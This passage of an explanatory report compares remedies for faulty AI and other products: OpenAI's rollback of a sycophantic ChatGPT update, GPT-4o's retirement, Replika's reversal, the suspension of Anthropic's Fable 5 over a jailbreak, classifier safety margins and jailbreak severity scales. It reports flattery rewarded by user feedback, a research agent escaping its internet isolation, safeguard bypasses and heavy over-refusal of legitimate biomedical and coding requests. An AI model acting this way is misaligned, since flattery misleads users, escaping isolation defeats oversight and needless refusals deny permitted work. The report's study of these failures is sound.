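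These figures are invented, and real rumours also slow down when they run out of new people to reach. Users can get round the limit by forwarding in several batches or copying the text into a new message, though each takes some effort. A fall in total forwards is a poor measure of success because the total includes jokes and family photos. A better measure is how many people a false message reaches before somebody corrects it.

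Volume limits do little when one use is enough to cause serious harm. If X had limited each Grok user to ten pictures a day, every user could still have digitally undressed ten women a day. A limit can make sense for a few days if the company can't yet isolate the faulty function and stopping the whole service would put people at risk. Otherwise it is better to block the function, or to stop the service until the company has found the fault.

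## OpenAI's rollback of a ChatGPT update

A company that still has an earlier version without the fault can restore it instead of limiting or withdrawing the service. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It recognised the fault two days after the update had reached everyone, and users had the previous version back about two days later. The rollback removed the update completely, but it is less clear how much sycophancy it removed, because the previous version also flattered people and OpenAI's accounts of the episode give no figures for either version.

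### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company expected users to notice little difference, so it made no announcement.

Users soon posted screenshots of ChatGPT's extravagant praise. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that ChatGPT reassured people even when they said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

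OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. A company can do this quickly because it doesn't have to change the model itself, but the model therefore keeps its tendency to flatter, and the instructions only suppress it. OpenAI says the change reduced much of the harm.

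On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began replacing the model with the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Free users got the old version first. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X on 29 April that paying users would follow.

OpenAI took two days to conclude that the update was faulty, which accounted for most of the delay. It then needed a few hours to change the prompt and a day to restore the old model. The update still reached many people, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

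### How training rewarded flattery

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies and adjusting the models to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

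OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. The invented scores below show how this can happen. In the example, a user tells the chatbot they plan to put their savings into a weak business idea, and training compares an honest reply with a flattering one.

| | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal, out of 10 | 8 | 5 |
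| User feedback, out of 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Score if feedback counts for 20% | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Score if feedback counts for 50% | 6.0 | 6.5 |

The scores from each signal are the same in both cases, but the flattering reply gets the higher total once feedback counts for half of it. OpenAI had tested the changes in the update separately, and each had looked beneficial. Waymo's school bus fault similarly arose from two functions that were harmless on their own.

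### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI tested the new model on prepared questions in subjects such as maths, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly measured harm that malicious users might do with the model, whereas a sycophantic chatbot harms well-meaning users.

The company also tested the model on a small number of users, recording their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies they preferred, and how they used the model. Because people often like a chatbot that agrees with them, a more sycophantic model can look better on all these measures. The trial therefore had the same weakness as the new training signal and was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy that the signal had helped cause.

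Small trials are also bad at detecting rare harms. Suppose that in a given week one user in 100,000 does something dangerous because the chatbot praised the idea. Among 500 million users, that would be 5,000 people. A trial with 10,000 users would have about a 90% chance of including none of them.

Some of the expert testers who talk to each new OpenAI model before its release reported that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Their impressions were the only grounds for holding back the update, and OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it. The company later called this "the wrong call".

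In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) considers this the company's biggest mistake. It clearly was a mistake in hindsight, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often testers have similar doubts about models that turn out to be fine. If they often do, blocking every such release would hold back many good models. A company could instead treat a tester's doubt as a reason for one more targeted test. In this case, OpenAI could have given both versions the same hundred bad plans and counted how many each endorsed.

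OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good. It also said it would explain even small updates to users.

### What the rollback achieved

OpenAI described the restored version as "more balanced", but it still showed some sycophancy. The company says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April 2025 update. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) still described the model's style as people-pleasing.

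When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it reported in the model's system card, a safety report, that sycophantic replies were about 70% less common in live use than with the latest version of GPT-4o. This suggests that GPT-4o still flattered people a good deal after the rollback, though the August version may have differed from the one OpenAI restored in April. The comparison also shows that OpenAI can measure sycophancy in real conversations, so it could have measured how much the rollback reduced it.

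Neither of OpenAI's accounts from the spring of 2025 includes such a measurement. After the rollback, a CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether she was a god, and it replied that no evidence supported this in the literal sense (CNN, 2025). That is only one prompt, and the story doesn't include the faulty version's answer to it. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, a former head of dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI asked what tests for sycophancy would have shown if the company had run them.

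Harm to users is harder to measure than flattery. Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might make important decisions based on advice meant to make them feel good. Nobody appears to have counted such decisions before and after the rollback, and some may have become known only months later.

Outsiders can no longer run the comparison because OpenAI removed the faulty version. The company still could if it kept a copy. It could also have run the comparison briefly during the rollback, when free users had the old version back and paying users still had the faulty one. Paying users probably use ChatGPT differently, so OpenAI would have had to compare the replies each group received with those the same group received the week before.

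A rollback also doesn't erase earlier conversations. As Microsoft found with Bing, a chatbot's earlier replies can influence its later ones. If, after the rollback, somebody continued a conversation from the weekend, the restored model would probably have received the flattering replies along with the new question. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory, which carries information over from previous chats, made sycophancy worse in some cases. Starting a new chat would have removed the old replies but not necessarily the memories.

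### The removal and return of GPT-4o

Users had no time to grow attached to the version that OpenAI removed in April, but many were attached to GPT-4o, which had been in ChatGPT since May 2024. OpenAI removed GPT-4o for most users when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Within hours, thousands of people were protesting, many of them under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

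OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days for paying subscribers, but not for free users. Reports differ on the date. Business Today's *OpenAI GPT-5 model faces backlash, company brings back legacy models for customers* (2025) says the model returned for subscribers after one day. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* says Altman promised its return on Sunday 10 August, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) dates the announcement to Tuesday 12 August.

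Some protesters had reasons other than the loss of a companion. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks; some did both. One person who used GPT-4o as a creative partner called its removal without notice a "huge blow to business". Many posts also objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice of model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who use a hashtag calling for a model's return are not typical of ChatGPT's users.

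*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers a far larger set of roughly 57,000 posts that the researchers could classify by theme. About 30% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI, and about 10% users' rights and AI governance. Another theme was how OpenAI handled the change, including how much notice it gave and whether the replacement was ready.

These protests are hard to interpret because GPT-4o's agreeable style was both a fault and one of the things people liked. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats them as grief over a lost attachment more than a rational assessment of what the new model could do. It cites a researcher's warning that a model designed to be emotionally responsive can lead its users to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. Attachment may explain why some users protested, but it doesn't explain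 the complaints about disrupted work. Attributing every protest to unhealthy attachment would also give a company an excuse to ignore its customers.

OpenAI promised to give notice before removing models in future, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4o Back For Paid ChatGPT Users*. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move important tasks, such as developing creative ideas, to another model. These subscribers had six months in all but only 15 days' notice of the final date, less than the 27 days Character.AI gave teenagers.

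OpenAI let business and education customers keep GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. It also left the model available to developers for the time being, so a determined user could still reach it through other software.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how many people wanted the model, since free users couldn't choose it. And if 500 million people used ChatGPT in a day, even 0.1% of them would be 500,000 people.

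### Replika's partial reversal

Replika, a companion app, had been through a similar reversal two years earlier. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data because of reports that minors could access sexual content. The company strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a subscriber feature, worldwide. The chatbots began answering sexual advances with "let's change the subject". The company had not warned users of the change, and roughly half of them considered themselves to be in a romantic relationship with their chatbot.

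*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 posts on Reddit forums about Replika from before and after the removal. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day. Posts containing phrases linked to mental health problems, such as "I want to die", rose from four (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%).

The share rose fivefold, but this is based on only 67 posts. Some people may also have come to the forums only because they were upset. Of the 100 posts related to serious conditions such as depression that the researchers read, 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles, and 32 of those connected the struggles to changes in Replika. The study is good evidence that the removal distressed some users, but it can't show how common this was.

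On 24 March, seven weeks after the removal, Replika let people who had signed up before 1 February return to their original chatbot, including the erotic role-play. This restored the feature to the people who missed it without offering it to newcomers. The cut-off date did less to address the regulator's concern, because a child could also have signed up in January, and only the new age checks could keep that child out.

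De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the option to go back helps. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate, from 0 to 100, how much they would mourn their original companion.

| Imagined update | No option to go back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion becomes cold and distant | 51 | 39 |
| Companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |

The option removed a little over a quarter of the grief that the cold companion caused. When nothing had changed, the option made people slightly more uneasy, perhaps because it led them to suspect a hidden difference. In another of the team's experiments, even an improvement in the companion's language ability raised the average from 14 to 21. All these participants only imagined an update, so the size of the effect in real life is uncertain.

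The results support reversing a bad update early. After a few days, most users still think of the old version as normal, so a rollback restores what they are used to. After a year, some rely on the newer version for work or in their evenings, and would find returning to the old one an unwelcome change. O'Brien and colleagues predicted that companies would hesitate to withdraw a model once many people depended on it, and OpenAI's quick reversal in August 2025 fits that prediction.

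### What a fast rollback requires

A company can restore an earlier version quickly only if it has kept one in working order. It also needs to have kept the software around the model, because an old model may not work properly with new filters, a new memory feature or a new system prompt. The fastest method is to keep the old version running alongside the new one for the first week or two and redirect users to it if something goes wrong. This ties up expensive computers, but it could shorten a 24-hour rollback to minutes.

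Rolling back an update also brings back any faults the update had fixed. If the ChatGPT update had fixed a security hole as well as introducing sycophancy, OpenAI would have had to accept one of the two problems or repair the old version before restoring it.

Central hosting matters just as much. Unlike Apple with its news summaries, OpenAI did not have to wait for users to install anything.

OpenAI met both of these conditions in April 2025, but it apparently had not decided beforehand how much flattery would trigger a rollback, so staff had to work it out over a weekend from complaints and internal data. A company could instead test a sample of a new model's replies every few hours after release and automatically restore the old model if the share that endorse harmful plans exceeds a fixed limit. With a low limit, the company would sometimes reverse a harmless update, but that mistake would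 matter little if the old version were still running.

### Models that nobody can recall

A company cannot roll back a model once it has published the weights, because it does not control the downloaded copies. The developer can delete the original file and publish a corrected one, but the old copies keep working, and the people who most like the flawed behavior have the least reason to replace them. Retrained versions under other names add to the problem, because the developer may not know they exist.

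Open weights limit every intermediate remedy:

| Remedy | What happens once people have the weights |
|---|---|
| Warning label | Anyone who builds an app with the model can leave it out |
| Audience restriction | The developer has no accounts to check or block |
| Feature gating | Users can remove external filters and retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse |
| Throttling | Only the user's own hardware limits how much they run it |
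| Staged rollback | The earlier version is just another file that people may or may not choose |

A developer that discovers a fault can still reach many ordinary users by persuading a few large hosting companies to remove or restrict their copies of the model. Many people rely on these companies because they lack the equipment to run a large model themselves. This approach does little to stop a user with bad intentions and enough hardware.

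For open-weight models, the main remedy has to come before the weights are published. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model for the second time. Altman said the company needed time for further safety tests and a review of high-risk areas because it could not reverse the release (Somatirtha, *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model*). A developer can also offer a model through its own servers for some months before publishing the weights, so that faults like the one in April appear while it can still correct them.

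Permanent copies do have an advantage for users, as the #Keep4o protests illustrate. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, the model's admirers could have kept using it as long as someone was willing to run it. But the sycophantic version of April 2025 would also have remained available.

### A stop within 35 seconds

OpenAI has since developed a much faster way to stop its models, but it applies to research and not to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Before a model leaves the research stage, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get round safety restrictions and how easy it is to monitor. Staff then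 use it in their ordinary work, and the company considers how it behaves there when deciding whether to release it.

These reviews give OpenAI more chances to catch a fault before the public sees it. Even with them, OpenAI would have caught the sycophantic update only if someone had been looking for sycophancy or the company had given more weight to its testers' doubts.

The fast stop applies at the research stage, to jobs in which models produce output for training, evaluation and data processing. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks these jobs and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 日本時事新聞 explains that the stop acts on the shared system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build an off switch into a program. The stop is not instant because the system stores each job's permission to run for a short time before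 checking it again. If Control Room fails, the models also stop.

OpenAI can use such a blunt control in research because stopping a training job doesn't interrupt anyone's service. Stopping ChatGPT would mean withdrawing it from hundreds of millions of people, so for a public product the company would still need a sound earlier version to return to.

The 35 seconds also exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research agent exploited a gap in its isolation from the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the job.

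## The suspension and staged return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, about a day after the US government heard that researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. The government had ordered Anthropic to restrict access by foreign nationals, but the company couldn't tell which users they were, so it cut off everyone. The withdrawal lasted almost three weeks. The model returned with a new safety classifier that Anthropic says almost always blocks the reported technique, but the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

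### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. By early June, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

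Fable 5 was the public version. Its classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 (*The Law of Stop*, 2026). This is a mild form of feature gating, because users who trigger the filter should still get an answer.

### From a warning to a shutdown

Within two days of the release, Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion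 in Anthropic, so it had little to gain from exaggerating the problem.

At 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The company missed the deadline, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a binding order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours later. This was faster than Waymo's school bus update, which took 12 days, and OpenAI's ChatGPT rollback, which took about a day, because switching a model off is much easier than repairing it.

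The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company says that Anthropic never refused to fix anything and that officials gave no details in the first call. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, which weakens the complaint about missing details, but Anthropic would still have had to guess what the officials meant.

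A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If so, a voluntary pause of a few days might have spared customers most of the disruption.

### Why a nationality rule affected everyone

According to Herrera and Nolan, Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available to users abroad or to any foreign national. The government treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

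A company can estimate a user's location from an internet address, as it might for country blocks like those on Grok, but location doesn't reveal nationality. The order barred a French engineer in Chicago but not an American colleague in the same office. Age checks can look for behaviour typical of teenagers, whereas a request to fix code doesn't show the programmer's nationality. To check this, Anthropic would have had to collect identity documents from its users, but the order took effect immediately.

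Even that would have missed people who use the model through another company's software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that such a rule can apply to internal tools and automated agents that send requests to the model.

The government probably based the restriction on nationality more because of its legal powers than because of the risk. An American criminal could use the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and before sending the letter, officials had asked Anthropic to take the models down for everyone. Export controls let them act at once. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), legal commentators saw this as the first use of such controls on access to a running model, rather than on chips or a model's weights.

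Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems and stood on "very shaky legal ground". A copy seen by Bloomberg News cited export laws but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Unlike an order under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the letter did not have to name a fix, and Anthropic had to work out over two and a half weeks of talks what would satisfy the government.

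### How serious was the jailbreak?

The government's concern was reasonable in principle. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release without safeguards, and Fable 5 was the same model behind a filter. If the filter failed, anyone with an account might get the full version's abilities. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way around the filter that gave access to the model's full cyber abilities.

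Anthropic disputes this. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

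If this is correct, suspending Fable 5 removed very little of the danger shown in the report, because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. However, the comparison covers only what the researchers obtained. Their technique still got past the model's safeguards, and it might have yielded more than they obtained. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, but it has not published enough for outsiders to check.

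Some outside experts agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the research report. She said the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that people defending a system normally ask. Her opinion carries some weight because she had read the report, though Anthropic had shown it to her.

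CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, treats the severity as unresolved. It also gives a reason for caution about Fable 5's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and within days extended it to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic disclosed this in its safety documentation. The company also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Both statements can be true, since a jailbreak may work in long tasks without working for every kind of request.

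The government gave its fullest public explanation at a House hearing in July. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The government does not appear to have published the evaluation, so the public record consists mostly of Anthropic's account and anonymous remarks by officials.

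Nobody has publicly linked the jailbreak to an attack. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company knew of no worrying jailbreak that had led to harm. The suspension therefore cannot be judged by a fall in incidents, and its benefit depends on what attackers might have done in those weeks. The disruption it caused is easier to see, because organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to repair their systems lost access to that model too, although the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5.

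### The return in stages

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Selected Glasswing partners | The public, with classifiers |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| From 26 June | Approved US organisations and their foreign staff; Anthropic's foreign staff | Nobody |
| 1 July | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners | The public worldwide, with an additional classifier |

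The version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense because Anthropic knew its Glasswing partners and could restore their access one at a time, while Fable 5 had to be safe for users it did not know. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick approved a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could apply this list, unlike the test it replaced.

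Lutnick withdrew the June order on 30 June. In a statement in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (the risk that they would reach the wrong people). DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively detect and address security risks.

CNAS recommends that the government choose its response according to the risk. The company could patch the particular jailbreak, correct its safeguards more generally, restrict access to people with a verified identity, or cut off the public. In June, the government in effect began by cutting off the public, then moved to a list of approved users, and finally accepted a patch. Starting with the most severe option is sensible if officials think an attack may be imminent and don't yet know how bad the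 flaw is. But they then need to assess the flaw within days, and CAISI would have been better prepared to do that with a standing process for testing jailbreaks, which CNAS also recommends.

### How the safety margin works

Anthropic's classifiers screen both users' requests and the model's output. According to Anthropic, they sort cybersecurity requests into four categories. The company prohibits tasks such as building ransomware. It also blocks high-risk work that security professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a client's network to test it, because it can't yet confirm who is asking. It allows much of the lower-risk work, such as looking for flaws that other models can already find, and intends to allow harmless tasks such as debugging.

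The boundaries between these categories are blurred, so Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this zone the safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100, harmful requests score 70 or more, and the company blocks everything that scores 40 or more. A user then finds a wording that lowers any score by 20 points. A request that would have scored 50 now gets through, but it was probably harmless. A harmful request that would have scored 70 now scores 50 and is still blocked. If the company had blocked only requests scoring 70 or more, the same wording would have let the harmful request through.

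Anthropic believes the Amazon jailbreak only got into the margin in this way. In the example's terms, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how many points the trick takes off, and settling that requires testing the trick on clearly harmful requests.

### What a 99% block rate covers

After the suspension, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may reveal something too vague to help an attacker. It also says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its own results.

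Unlike a recall's completion rate, the 99% figure measures whether the fix works, but only against one known technique. Google's block on two questions about liver tests may have worked perfectly for those questions, but readers got round it with an abbreviation. The success rate of skilled attackers using techniques the classifier has not seen matters more, but it is much harder to measure.

A 1% failure rate also matters more if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, somebody who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can look for repeated attempts, which are risky for the attacker only if the company notices them and closes the account in time.

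Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no rate. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained about blocked questions on basic biology and tighter restrictions on coding. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged only one harmless request in 200, a programmer who sent 200 such requests a day would have about one flagged daily.

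### Independent tests of the fallback

Researchers outside Anthropic have since measured how often the fallback operates. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents in restricted computing environments, Fable 5 handled 72.4% of the trials alone, Opus 4.8 handled 12.9% alone, and the two models shared the remaining 14.7%. The weaker model was therefore involved in more than a quarter of the trials. The rate is probably lower for ordinary programming, since tasks about permissions and security controls are more likely to look suspicious.

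*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that the model refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions in RareBench, a set of problems about diagnosing rare diseases. These refusals concern Anthropic's biology safeguards, not the new cybersecurity classifier, but they show how much legitimate use a wide safety margin can block.

The fallback also failed to appear in the biomedical test, where the researchers logged 1,945 refusals across all their benchmarks and found no sign that Opus 4.8 had answered any of them. One possible explanation is that a developer's software has to request the fallback, as the software used in *Permission Denied* did each time, and otherwise may get only a refusal. If so, people using Fable 5 through another company's program could get no answer to a question that Anthropic's own app would pass to Opus 4.8. Claude's election safeguards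 raised a similar problem, because some of them existed only in the app.

Blocking one company's models also leaves its rivals' models available. *MobileCybench* (2026) tested AI agents on finding vulnerabilities in mobile apps. Anthropic's systems blocked at least one request in 24 of 96 runs with Opus 4.8 and 42 of 99 with the newer Claude Opus 5. The study recorded no such blocks in 276 runs with three models from other companies. The comparison is not exact, because the Claude models ran in different software and Fable 5 was not tested. But it suggests that a person whose request Anthropic blocks could often switch to another company's model.

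The agent still found a vulnerability in 11 of the 66 runs affected by the blocks. This is good for defenders, but an attacker might have been just as successful.

### A scale for matching the remedy to the harm

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It rates jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the last. The rating combines four scores:

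| What the scale measures | When a jailbreak scores high |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | It gives attackers abilities well beyond those of existing tools |
| Breadth | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into a working attack takes little effort |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily find or obtain it |

The total sets the minimum rating. Assessors can raise it if they think the scores understate the danger, for example because the company has no quick fix. A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0.

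If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension would rate CJS-0. The government evidently thought it far more serious. The scale would have made clear that the two sides disagreed about capability gain, but someone would still have had to test the jailbreak to decide who was right. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, an essay co-written by Adam Gleave, who leads the testing organisation FAR.AI, criticises AI companies for contesting the severity of what outside testers find and setting their own timetables for fixing it. The scale would not change this if companies applied it to themselves.

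Measuring capability gain against other tools has a further weakness. If five companies' models all have the same dangerous ability, each company can score a jailbreak of its own model at zero because the other four models are available. This is a fair reason not to withdraw one model alone, since that would achieve little, but the same reasoning would let all five companies leave the problem unfixed.

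CNAS proposed a rival test that considers how many kinds of request a jailbreak works for, whether it works in long tasks as well as single exchanges, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could use it. The main difference is that CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce the jailbreak, try it on several companies' models and rate it themselves. This seems more likely to settle a dispute, provided the agencies have enough staff to finish within days.

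Anthropic also has not specified a remedy for each rating on its scale. It has promised to begin temporary measures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, but has made no equivalent commitment for the lower levels. In late November, its website still described the scale as an early draft, and neither the company nor its partners appear to have adopted a final version.

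### A pause before release

On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson, 2026). Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

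The pause leaves existing models on the market, so it doesn't remedy faults in them. Its advantage is that nobody yet depends on the models it holds back. When Fable 5 was suspended in June, customers had to find a replacement immediately, whereas a late release only makes them wait for an improvement.

Amodei called the delays costly, though Anthropic's shares rose after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan also reports that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates, once its closest allies. Anthropic therefore had reasons to announce a pause besides the state of its classifiers.

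Anthropic chose the standard its classifiers must meet, and can end the pause when it decides they have met it. Johnson reports that the company has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access to its models similar to what employees have. These evaluators could test the improved classifiers before the next release and publish how often new jailbreaks succeed and how often the filter blocks ordinary work. Anthropic did not give either rate for Fable 5 in July.

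## Comparable remedies for medicines and phones

Outsiders had to rely on Anthropic for figures on Fable 5's new classifier, but they can often check for themselves whether a remedy for a flawed medicine worked. Insurers and health services record people's prescriptions and illnesses, so researchers can compare prescribing before and after a warning. Such records show that a strong warning on a dangerous heartburn drug barely changed who took it. Strict controls on an acne drug may have added little to the milder ones they replaced. A phone maker had more success, recovering nearly all of its faulty phones, partly by making them unusable.

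### Five years of warnings about cisapride

Cisapride, sold in the United States as Propulsid, relieved night-time heartburn. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in July 1993. It disturbed the heart rhythm of some patients, occasionally fatally. Most of these patients were taking certain other drugs or had an illness, such as heart disease, that made the disturbance more likely. A warning therefore seemed suitable, because a doctor who knew which drugs and illnesses raised the risk could give those patients something else.

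The manufacturer told the FDA about the problem in January 1995, and the label changed a month later. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006), a report by Congress's auditors, describes what happened next.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 1995 | The label lists drugs that patients must not combine with cisapride, and the manufacturer writes to doctors |
| September 1995 | A boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, covers the dangerous combinations |
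| June 1998 | The FDA extends the box to illnesses that rule out cisapride, and advises trying other heartburn treatments first |
| November 1998 | Patients get a printed guide, and the drug comes in single-dose packs |
| June 1999 and January 2000 | The FDA announces further drugs and disorders that rule out cisapride, and recommends tests |
| July 2000 | The manufacturer withdraws cisapride, except for certain patients in a limited-access programme |

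Smalley, Shatin and colleagues (2000), in *Contraindicated use of cisapride*, measured the effect of the June 1998 warning using records from two managed care organisations (a type of American health insurer) and one state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. For the year before the warning and the year after it, they calculated the share of cisapride users who should not have been taking the drug because they had an illness or took another medicine listed on the label.

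The share fell from 26% to 24% at the first site, from 30% to 28% at the second and from 60% to 58% at the third. Smalley and colleagues concluded that the warning had "no material effect". They found only minor reductions among people who started cisapride after the warning. Doctors may hesitate to stop a drug that a patient already takes without trouble, but that doesn't explain why they kept starting new patients on it.

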